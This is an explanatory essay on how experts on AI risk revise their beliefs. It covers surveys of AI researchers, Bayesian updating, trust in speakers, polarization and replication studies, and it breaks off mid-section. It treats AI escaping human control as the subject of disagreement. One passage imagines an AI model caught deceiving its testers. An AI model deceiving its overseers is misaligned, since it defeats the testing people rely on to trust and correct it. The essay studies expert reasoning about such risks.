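# Changing expert minds about speculative technology risks: evidence on persuasion, tone and audience

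## What the experts disagree about and how a change of mind is measured

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree about whether advanced AI systems could escape human control and do irreversible damage. Some put the chance that AI kills everyone near one in two, while others put it below one in a hundred or think nobody should attach a number to it. These people read the same papers and sometimes work for the same companies, and many of them would like to change one another's minds.

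A researcher who thinks a colleague is badly wrong about AI risk can say so gently or scathingly, in private or in a post seen by thousands of people, and can begin with the colleague's good points or go straight to the error. Psychologists and communication researchers have run many experiments on whether choices like these matter, but mostly with lay readers. There are also studies of experts changing their minds, but most of them didn't examine tone. Working out how to persuade the colleague requires both kinds of evidence, and the answer depends on what exactly the experts disagree about and what would count as a change of mind.

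### A danger with no track record

A speculative risk is a harm that a technology might cause but has not yet caused. Unlike with airline crashes, there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability. Loss of control over advanced AI is one example. Another, and the one that worries people most, is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

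Most mistaken beliefs eventually meet contrary evidence. A doctor who overrates a drug, for example, sees patients fail to recover. Mistaken beliefs about existential catastrophe are corrected late or never. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, by the AI researcher Irving (2026), takes its title from this difficulty. Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Suppose one researcher holds that figure for the period up to 2100 and another says 1%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the evidence will favour the second researcher by only about two to one, because survival had a 99% chance on that researcher's view and a 50% chance on the first's. One toss of heads is equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. If humanity goes extinct instead, the evidence will favour the first researcher by fifty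 to one, but nobody will be alive to change their mind.

Questions about the nearer future do get answered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, which is at least relevant to the forecast.

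Researchers also get feedback from the speed of AI progress, and they have responded by shortening their timelines. The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, which in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares their answers with those from a similar survey fourteen months earlier, before the launch of ChatGPT. In the earlier survey, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the later one, that date was 2047. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Opinion about the danger did change somewhat, since the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and a median can miss such changes when people answer in round numbers.

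### Who counts as an expert

These studies treat three groups as experts. Machine learning researchers build and study AI systems. AI safety researchers study how such systems could fail or get out of control. Forecasters, including superforecasters, specialise in estimating the probability of future events of any kind.

AI researchers, safety researchers and superforecasters have different strengths, and their estimates reflect this. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Safety researchers know the arguments for catastrophe best, but many presumably joined the field because they already found those arguments convincing, so a high average among them partly reflects who enters the field. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody can yet check whether their skill extends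 to an unprecedented event decades away. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI specialists and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally.

Experts' employers and careers matter too. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, recommend scepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. This advice applies to company staff whose shares depend on AI, and could equally apply to people whose funding depends on AI being dangerous.

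*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a forecasting project on AI progress and adoption, found that about half the variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The questions concerned matters such as electricity use and working hours, not extinction. If the same pattern holds for extinction forecasts, the colleague whom the researcher wants to correct may be much less sure than a single quoted number suggests.

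### How the question shapes the disagreement

Asked for a probability, AI researchers look fairly worried. Asked what worries them, most of them talk about something else.

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers to take their survey, and kept 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) all came up more often. Karanam, who did most of the coding of the answers, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat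 of AI?* that a slightly larger group, counted separately at 4%, worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Together the two categories cover at most about 7% of the answers.

These results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation, which is already here, as the top worry. The 2023 survey shows the same pattern within one sample. Respondents rated eleven scenarios by how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals did not make the top five. Also, when a survey asks only for the greatest worry, respondents can't report their second greatest.

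Surveyors disagree about whether to ask researchers for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and conceals how diverse and uncertain their views are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* carried a related complaint, that putting extinction in the question promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies in the *FAQ* on its methods that three of four differently worded questions produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. This is good evidence that the exact wording did not create the number, but it does not answer the objection to asking for a number, since all four questions asked for one.

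In the same survey, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was phrased. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. For machines outperforming people at every task, the first format put even odds 17 years away and the second put them 34 years away. Asking about "all occupations" instead of "all tasks" moved the date for even odds from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Two experts whose timelines differ by seventy years might therefore be answering slightly different questions.

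Definitions can also make experts' estimates misleading. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but a financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people disagreed about what share of all catastrophic risk comes from AI, partly because some thought AI was so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others counted the non-AI routes as separate risks. Two such people could give different percentages even if they agreed about every future event.

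Changes in policy views are also hard to measure. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, against 39% for faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems. Opinion may well have shifted that far, but the pace that would make someone most optimistic can differ from the policy that person favours. The two surveys also used different samples, so they cannot show that any individual changed sides, let alone why.

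### Four things that can change

Studies of persuasion measure several outcomes, but accounts of these studies often treat them as one. For the researcher and the colleague, one outcome can easily change without the others.

Persuasion properly means *belief change*, a measured shift in an attitude or in what someone thinks is true. For AI risk, the natural measure is credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. Experimenters can measure it before and after an argument, or compare it between people randomly assigned to different versions of the argument.

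*Credibility ratings* record how competent, honest or trustworthy readers judge a speaker or message to be. A colleague can find a researcher unpleasant and still think the researcher is right. Speakers on AI risk may start with a credibility disadvantage however polite they are, since 55% of those asked in the 2023 survey attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

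*Willingness to keep talking* means replying, agreeing to meet, or reading the next paper. An expert can remain willing after a conversation that changed none of their beliefs, and that willingness may matter more than a small immediate change in belief if the argument takes several exchanges to make.

*Action* covers what people do, such as changing research topic, resigning or signing a letter. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The text refers to "a real risk" that capabilities outrun human understanding or control, and a person could sign it whether they put that risk at 2% or 60%. People can also hold a belief without acting on it. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of the computer scientist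 Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced system will fulfil a request to the letter and miss what people really wanted. 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

### Blunt, hostile and personal

Everyday words like "rude" and "harsh" cover at least three ways of addressing an opponent, and experiments that mix them are hard to interpret.

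Bluntness is stating an unwelcome claim plainly, without hedging or insult, as in "Your safety plan fails at the second step, and I think it would get people killed." Hostility is insulting, contemptuous or aggressive wording, which much of the research calls incivility, as in "This plan is garbage, and reading it was a waste of an afternoon." A personal attack criticises the opponent's character, motives or competence instead of the argument, as in "You believe the plan works because your salary depends on it."

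Hostility and personal attack often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The remark about the salary could be made politely and still be a personal attack, while the remark about garbage is hostile but criticizes only the plan. The opposite of a hostile manner is receptiveness, which is wording that shows willingness to consider the other side, for instance by acknowledging its points and hedging one's own. A writer can state a conclusion bluntly and still be receptive to objections.

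### How large an effect is, and on whom

Experiments on tone usually report an effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose one group reads a polite argument about AI risk, another reads a hostile version, and both then give a credence from 0 to 100. If the standard deviation is 25 points and the polite group averages 5 points higher, *d* is 5/25, or 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the polite group would score above the hostile group's average, compared with 50% if tone had no effect.

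Credences about extinction cluster near zero, so a percentage-point scale can miss large changes. If a colleague goes from 0.4% to 5%, their estimate has risen more than tenfold but by less than 5 points, which would be too little to count as a small effect in the example above. A *d* for one outcome also can't be used to infer the effect on another. For example, wording that lowers trust in a speaker by half a standard deviation may not reduce belief in the speaker's claim.

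Detecting small effects also requires large samples. A study needs roughly 400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2. Researchers can recruit that many lay readers, but seldom that many specialists. When the AI evaluation group METR (2025) ran a pilot survey to find where experts disagree most about AI speeding up AI research, its panel had eight domain experts and ten superforecasters. The difficulty of recruiting specialists is one reason so much of the evidence on tone comes from the general public.

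It is uncertain whether the effect of tone on lay readers carries over to specialists, for whom it could be weaker or stronger. A lay reader who meets an insulting comment about an unfamiliar technology has little else to go on, so may treat the insult as a clue to whether the writer is reliable. A specialist can check the argument and has probably heard it before, which should make tone matter less. But the specialist may also have a published position to defend, peers watching, and a critic they may have to work with next year, none of which applies to a lay participant in an experiment. An insult could therefore make it harder for the specialist to concede the point.

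## How an argument changes a belief, and why trust in the speaker matters

A reader who takes an insult as a clue to the writer's reliability may be reasoning well. According to probability theory, how far an argument should change a belief depends on the speaker's reliability as well as the argument's content. People often fall short of this standard, but it shows how a reasonable listener would respond, which is useful to know before blaming a failure to persuade on a stubborn listener or a rude speaker.

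### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a credence when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the colleague's credence that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe is 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. The researcher then makes an argument the colleague hasn't heard before. The colleague thinks a reliable speaker would have a 90% chance of making such an argument if the claim were true and a 30% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 19 and the credence rises to about 14%.

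An argument can be evidence for a claim even if it contains no new facts, because nobody has worked out all the consequences of what they know, and true claims tend to have more good arguments in their favour than false ones. In 2006 the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford defended this view as a general theory of what makes arguments strong or weak.

The theory can explain why arguments of the same form differ in strength. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) contrasts the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them with the argument that a drug is safe because fifty studies found no side effects. The drug argument is stronger because fifty studies would probably have found any side effects, whereas nobody knows how to disprove ghosts. By the same test, "nobody has shown that AI will escape human control" is reassuring only if somebody would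 probably have shown it by now if it were true.

### Adding the speaker

The colleague can't be sure that the researcher is reliable. Hahn and colleagues handle this by averaging over two possibilities, a reliable speaker and an unreliable one. If *r* is the probability that the speaker is reliable, the likelihood ratio becomes:

effective ratio = [*r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*q*] / [*r*·*b* + (1 − *r*)·*q*]

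Here *a* is the chance that a reliable speaker makes the argument if the claim is true (0.9 above), and *b* is the chance if it is false (0.3 above). An unreliable speaker makes the argument with probability *q* in both cases, because what they say doesn't depend on the truth. Let *q* be 0.6.

If the colleague's trust in the researcher is 0.8, the top line is 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84 and the bottom line is 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. The ratio is 2.33, which raises the credence from 5% to about 11%. If trust is only 0.3, the ratio is 0.69/0.51, or 1.35, and the credence rises to less than 7%. The last column of the table shows the results for a much stronger argument, one that a reliable speaker would never make if the claim were false.

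| Trust in the speaker (*r*) | Effective ratio | Credence afterwards | Credence afterwards if *b* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13.6% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 2.33 | 10.9% | 26.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

When people distrust a speaker, improving the argument does very little to persuade them. There is a limit to how much evidence from a partly reliable source can change a belief, however strong the evidence is.

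Hostility could weaken a sound argument in this way. If insulting wording cuts the colleague's trust from 0.8 to 0.3, the colleague's belief ends up under 7% instead of at 11%, without any mistake in reasoning. This example assumes that insults lower trust, which the formula can't establish but experiments on tone can test.

Distrust also weakens some arguments less than others. Suppose the argument is a proof or a repeatable experiment, which an unreliable speaker would seldom produce, so that *q* is 0.1. Cutting trust from 0.8 to 0.3 then lowers the final credence from 13% to 10%, a smaller loss than before. A specialist who can check every step needs hardly any trust in the speaker. But specialists can seldom check every step of an argument about AI risk, because such arguments often draw on unpublished results or on a selection of studies that the listener has to assume is fair.

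Lay people seem to combine content and source roughly as the formula implies. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues, including one in which a speaker says a drug is safe. The evidence was either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about it either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the other person in the dialogue should be. Stronger evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. But the students were judging what ought to convince someone else, and the sources differed in reputation rather than politeness.

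### How an argument changes trust

So far, the colleague's trust in the speaker has stayed fixed. In practice, people also judge speakers by what they say. If an acquaintance says that vaccines cause autism, most listeners become much more doubtful about the acquaintance and at most slightly more doubtful about vaccines.

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which a listener revises belief in a claim and trust in its source together. The source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose reports have no connection with the truth, and the listener uses each report to judge which is more likely. The same reasoning applies to the researcher and the colleague. At a credence of 5%, the colleague thinks a reliable speaker had only a 33% chance of making this argument, compared with 60% for an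 unreliable one. So the colleague's trust in the researcher falls from 80% to 69%, even as the credence rises. A listener who started with a credence of 50% would keep the same trust in the researcher, and one who started at 90% would raise it to 85%.

A researcher who argues for an unlikely conclusion therefore loses some credibility with sceptics, however polite the wording, and gains some with people who already agree. Experiments with lay people fit this pattern. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants at first lowered their opinion of a source that supported an unlikely hypothesis. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) also found that people judge a source partly by how expected its claim is.

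It is less clear that people should reason this way over a long argument. Merdes and colleagues point out that if a listener revises trust after each report and uses the revised figure to weigh the next one, the final belief depends on the order of the reports, which is hard to defend as rational. Someone whose starting belief is badly wrong will also come to distrust accurate speakers, and will then discount what they say next. In the philosopher Olsson's rival model, a listener can even conclude that a source is systematically wrong, in which case each new argument from that source pushes the listener away from its conclusion.

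### Why an expert may reasonably move less

An expert who barely reacts to an argument may simply have heard it before. If the colleague read the argument ten years ago, the 5% estimate already reflects it, and counting it again would be a mistake. The only other evidence is that the researcher finds the argument convincing, which is weak evidence if the colleague already knew that.

Experts may also doubt that speakers are independent of one another. If two researchers separately reach the same argument and the colleague trusts each at 0.8, the odds are multiplied by 2.33 twice and the credence reaches about 22%. If the second researcher got the argument from the first, the credence should stay at about 11%. People working on AI risk read the same few books and often talk to one another, so agreement among ten of them may be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

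A speaker's stake in the outcome can matter in the same way, because in the formula someone who would argue the same case whether or not it was true counts as unreliable, however much they know.

For these reasons, an expert's small change of mind is hard to interpret. A 1% shift could come from stubbornness, resentment of the speaker's tone, or a correct judgement that there was little new to learn.

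### Can reasonable people go on disagreeing?

A theorem in probability theory appears to rule out lasting disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people reach it if they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

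Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an abstract example, which can be restated with cups. A ball is under one of four cups, each equally likely, and Ann and Bob want to know whether it is under cup 1 or cup 4. Ann learns that it is under cup 1 or 2, so she puts the probability at one half. Bob learns only that it is not under cup 4, so he puts it at one third. Each can work out the other's estimate, and they still differ. But if Bob announces one third and Ann replies that she is still at one half, Bob can rule out cup 3, because if the ball were there, Ann would have dropped to zero after his announcement. Bob then moves to one half as well.

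Bob learned something when Ann kept her estimate the same. Experts can learn from one another this way only if they believe the other person's estimate is an honest response to evidence and not a debating position.

However, exchanging probabilities is a slow way to share evidence. In another of Aumann's examples, two people estimate the chance that a coin of unknown bias will come up heads. Someone who has seen one toss, a head, should say two in three, and so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only "two in three" can't tell which tosses the speaker saw. Two experts who exchange only their probabilities of catastrophe have the same problem, and would do better to exchange reasons.

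Real disagreements persist mainly because the theorem's conditions are not met. People may start from different priors. Aumann adds that even people who respect each other's intelligence may suspect each other of systematic bias, and he reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. People arguing about AI risk often suspect each other of both, and each side has an explanation for why the other finds its own view comfortable.

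### When the same evidence drives people apart

Two people can also see the same evidence and reasonably change their beliefs in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this sometimes follows from Bayes' rule, although psychologists used to treat it as irrational.

In one example, Smith and Jones leave a half-finished chess game in a common room, and Alice and Bob glance at the board. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is. They agree about chess and about the board, but the likelihood ratio for the claim that Smith is better is above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob.

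The same evidence can move two people in opposite directions only when some further belief affects what the evidence means. If they disagree only about the hypothesis, and agree on how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, the evidence must move them in the same direction.

Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1991 study by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was not. Perhaps the supporters thought that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe plant contains them, while the opponents thought that a safe plant does not break down. This explanation shows that the readers could have been reasoning well, but not that they were. Readers might divide in the same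 way over a report that an AI company had caught one of its models deceiving its testers and had fixed the problem. Some would see proof that testing works, and others would wonder how many cases the testers missed.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people ever polarize for good reasons. They gave 417 online participants an invented medical case in which the patient had one of four diseases, grouped into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class was more likely, saw two test results that contradicted each other, and answered again. In one condition, the result that went against the first answer named a very rare disease, so it was probably a mistake, and a Bayesian would have become more certain of the first answer. Most often, though, participants became less certain. When the experimenters pointed out that the tests could not both be right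 and asked which was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, against 22% in a control condition, so the responses shifted towards the Bayesian answer but many participants still did not reach it.

In practice, it helps researchers to find the further belief that affects how people interpret the evidence. More evidence about containment failures will not settle an argument between people who disagree about what a contained failure means, and that disagreement may be the crux.

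### Expecting to change one's mind

Bayes' rule also limits what people can expect their own future beliefs to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the limit in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the average of the credences a person might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the credence they hold now. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*:

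P(*H*) = P(*E*)·P(*H*|*E*) + P(not *E*)·P(*H*|not *E*)

Witch-hunters broke this rule when they took an accused woman's flight as proof of guilt but, if she stayed, said the devil had detained her. A person makes the same mistake by taking an AI system's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as equally strong proof that it is hiding something.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the rule to argue that many people should worry more about AI now. Carlsmith had noticed that each impressive new model made people more afraid, including people who had expected AI to improve. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. If they say 10% today because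 GPT-6 still feels remote, they are ignoring an increase in worry that they can already predict.

Under this rule, people can still predict the direction of a change. This person has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, so the two balance. But the rule limits large increases. A person's credence should never have more than a one in *x* chance of multiplying by *x*, since otherwise those cases alone would raise their average future credence above its present value. Someone at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. Likewise, people nearly certain of catastrophe should think it very unlikely that they will ever feel much hope.

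Carlsmith applied the test to his own 2021 report, which put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be developed by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that, once such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He expected to be much more worried than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

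The argument is unusual in requiring little trust in the speaker, because every number in it comes from the listener. A researcher can ask a colleague how likely it is that AI systems will do most scientific research in five years, and what the colleague would expect to think if that happened.

This reasoning works only if the listener has good reason to trust their future view. Someone with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply on the plane, but they should not raise it beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this and says that when to trust a future view is a matter of judgement, but he tends to trust his own because he will have seen more by then. A sceptic could fairly reply that an impressive demonstration may frighten people more than it informs them.

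Some increases in worry are also predictable and harmless. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat has an 80% chance of approaching a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. That risk will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears to say that the river is clear, although the passengers will probably survive. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but probably manageable could grow more worried in the same way as the technology gets closer. That would justify a rise from 8% to 10%, but not to 50%.

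The pattern that troubled Carlsmith does not always hold. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' timelines shortened after the launch of ChatGPT, but their estimates of the danger did not rise.

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst rejects the rule itself, arguing that a shift in opinion can be rational even when the person could predict its direction. People often know which way their choices will shift their opinions. Someone who takes a job at an AI safety organisation, for example, may expect to leave it more worried. Standard Bayesian theory counts such a predictable shift as irrational. So do models like that of Jern and colleagues, in which evidence can divide people but nobody can predict which way their own opinion will move on average. If Dorst is right, expecting to be more worried later is not always a reason to be more worried now.

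Carlsmith also warns against taking the arithmetic too seriously. Someone pressed for the probability that a potato will be the next US president might say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40. By the rule, a jump that size had at most one chance in ten billion, but it shows only that the first number was made up. A person who discovers that an old estimate was much too low should say "oops" and correct it, rather than hold the new one down to stay consistent.

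### Does one number hide too much?

All of this assumes that a single probability can represent what an expert thinks. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, the share of stars among the sides you know. But at least one of the six sides has a star and as many as four could, so the chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility, and the gap between them is ignorance.

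An expert who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, or almost no evidence at all. Lohn considers an earlier study in which a group sceptical about AI risk estimated the chance of extinction at 0.1% and a concerned group estimated it at 25%. Mathematically, both groups could have seen equally little evidence for catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it and how much they did not know. Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

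The alternative also has difficulties, several of which Lohn concedes. Two standard methods for combining experts' answers can give very different results. In one of Lohn's examples, the same two experts' answers give a Plausibility of catastrophe of 4% by one method and 32% by the other. People also have less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than estimating probabilities, and may do it less accurately.

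A Bayesian can also reply that ordinary probability does represent ignorance, through how far new evidence would move a credence. The person who saw one head and the person who saw three heads and a tail both put the chance of heads at two in three. If the next toss is a tail, the first drops to 50% and the second only to 57%. That calculation relies on an agreed starting assumption that every bias of the coin is equally likely. There is no agreed starting assumption about advanced AI, but the researcher can still ask the colleague what evidence would change the 5%, and by how much.

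## How scientists and other specialists revise their beliefs when evidence arrives

Psychologists have had to decide how much new evidence should change their beliefs about their own field. In three projects published between 2014 and 2018, teams of laboratories retested 51 prominent findings with large samples and reproduced only 55% of them. Anyone who had believed the other findings now had good reason to doubt them, and researchers could measure how much people's beliefs changed.

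### Psychologists and failed replications

*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports a study of 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards. Each read summaries of three published experiments that large teams were repeating, and estimated the probability that each effect was more than trivial (*d* above 0.1). Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the results of the repeat experiments and gave new estimates. McDiarmid used the first estimates to calculate what the new ones would have been under Bayes' rule.

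| | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that should lower confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Results that should raise confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

When evidence went against an effect, the psychologists lowered their confidence in it by 35 points, or about 1.4 standard deviations. This was a large change, but smaller than the 58-point fall required by the benchmark. If we treat the averages as one person's beliefs, that person reacted as if the evidence favoured "no real effect" by about 4 to 1, when it actually favoured it by about 31 to 1.

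The benchmark assumes that people fully trust the new results, and they may have reason not to. Suppose a sound replication would fail 90% of the time if there were no effect and 3% of the time if there were one. Suppose also that a psychologist sees a 30% chance that this replication differed too much from the original to be informative, and thinks such a study would fail half the time. By the formula for a partly reliable source, the psychologist's confidence should then fall from 63% to about 27%, which almost exactly matches the observed drop. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, though, because when psychologists rated a replication as high in quality and only slightly different from the original, their confidence still ended at 17%, against a benchmark of 4%.

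McDiarmid expected psychologists to resist unwelcome results and found little sign that they did. Among participants who rated the replication's methods both before and after learning the outcome, those with the most faith in the original effect did not become noticeably more critical. People who wanted an effect to be real lowered their confidence more than others did, but very slightly less than others who had started out equally confident. Those who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias were no better at revising their beliefs than anyone else. People who scored higher on intellectual humility revised their beliefs a little further in the right direction.

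The conditions made it easier for participants to change their minds. They answered in private, and few can have been judging their own work, because the experiments came from a common pool. Researchers rarely point out errors in their own studies publicly, as Rohrer et al. observe, and doing so can damage their reputations.

In another study, scientists made the opposite mistake and revised their beliefs too much. In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons asked people collecting data for six multi-laboratory replications about their beliefs before data collection, after they saw their own laboratory's results, and after everyone's results were in. According to *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, a conference abstract reporting the findings, the 214 scientists' belief in an effect fell sharply when a result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance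 alone could fairly easily have produced it, and the size of the measured effect made little difference.

The two studies used different participants and methods, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Many scientists may consider only whether a result is statistically significant. They would then overreact when a small study narrowly misses the threshold, and underreact when a huge study finds an effect of almost exactly zero. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023) supports this explanation. Only about 2% of the researchers in its two experiments combined a set of results as Bayes' rule requires, while many gave answers consistent with counting the successful and failed studies.

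### Policymakers and development specialists

People who use research to decide how to spend money also revise their beliefs in response to it, though with some predictable errors. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, analysed answers from 378 people, most of whom they recruited at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops the two banks ran. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were split almost evenly between researchers and practitioners, such as aid agency staff.

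Participants considered an imaginary programme to raise school enrolment, which stood at 90%. They spread probability over its possible effects, saw two invented study results and then spread it again. Vivalt and Coville measured how much weight each person gave to the new results:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

The weight a person gives to new studies, *k*, is 0 for someone who ignores them and 1 for someone who adopts their result outright. For a Bayesian, *k* depends on how precise the old estimate and the new result are. If the two are equally uncertain, *k* is one half, so a person who expected a gain of 2 percentage points and saw a result of 4 should now expect 3.

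Some participants, chosen at random, saw results better than they had expected, and others saw results equally far below their expectations. People gave more weight to the good news. With the most extreme answers excluded, *k* was about 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. When Vivalt and Coville kept only answers between 0 and 1, the gap shrank to 0.08 and could have been due to chance. People also paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville calculate that a typical respondent with both biases who read six new studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points, where a Bayesian would expect 4.1, and would be too sure of that estimate.

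Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their estimates, though they knew less about the programmes. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they revised their estimates, which suggests that they disagreed mainly because they had seen different evidence. But the data are noisy. Only 55% of the *k* values, which measure how far an estimate moved toward the new evidence, fell between 0 and 1. The rest of the responses overshot the evidence or moved away from it.

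Participants also took more account of precision when they saw how many people a study had included than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. This is one of the few results on specialists in which presenting the same evidence differently affected how much they changed their beliefs, although the presentations differed in the statistics they used, not in their politeness.

Evidence can also change what officials do. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2019), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, were willing to pay to learn research findings, revised their beliefs when they heard them, and valued larger studies more. In another, telling mayors that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes raised the share of municipalities using such letters by about 10 percentage points. Good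 Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with local officials across the United States in which strong evidence also shifted attitudes.

Politicians do worse when evidence bears on their ideology. Christensen and Moynihan asked politicians to use performance figures to identify the better service provider. The politicians were right 92% of the time when the answer suited their political beliefs and 57% when it didn't. Requiring people to justify their answers reduced this bias among the general public but increased it among politicians. This is discouraging evidence for the idea that making experts defend their views will make those views more accurate, although politicians get unusual amounts of practice at defending a position.

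### Judging a study by its conclusion

Scientists can also discount evidence by deciding that the study behind it was badly done. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, the psychologist Koehler (1993) tested this on parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic powers, and on members of sceptics' organisations. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), each scientist received a report of an invented telepathy experiment, in which one person tries to identify what another is looking at. The reports described either careful or sloppy methods, and results that either supported telepathy or did not. Between 30% and 38% of those contacted replied.

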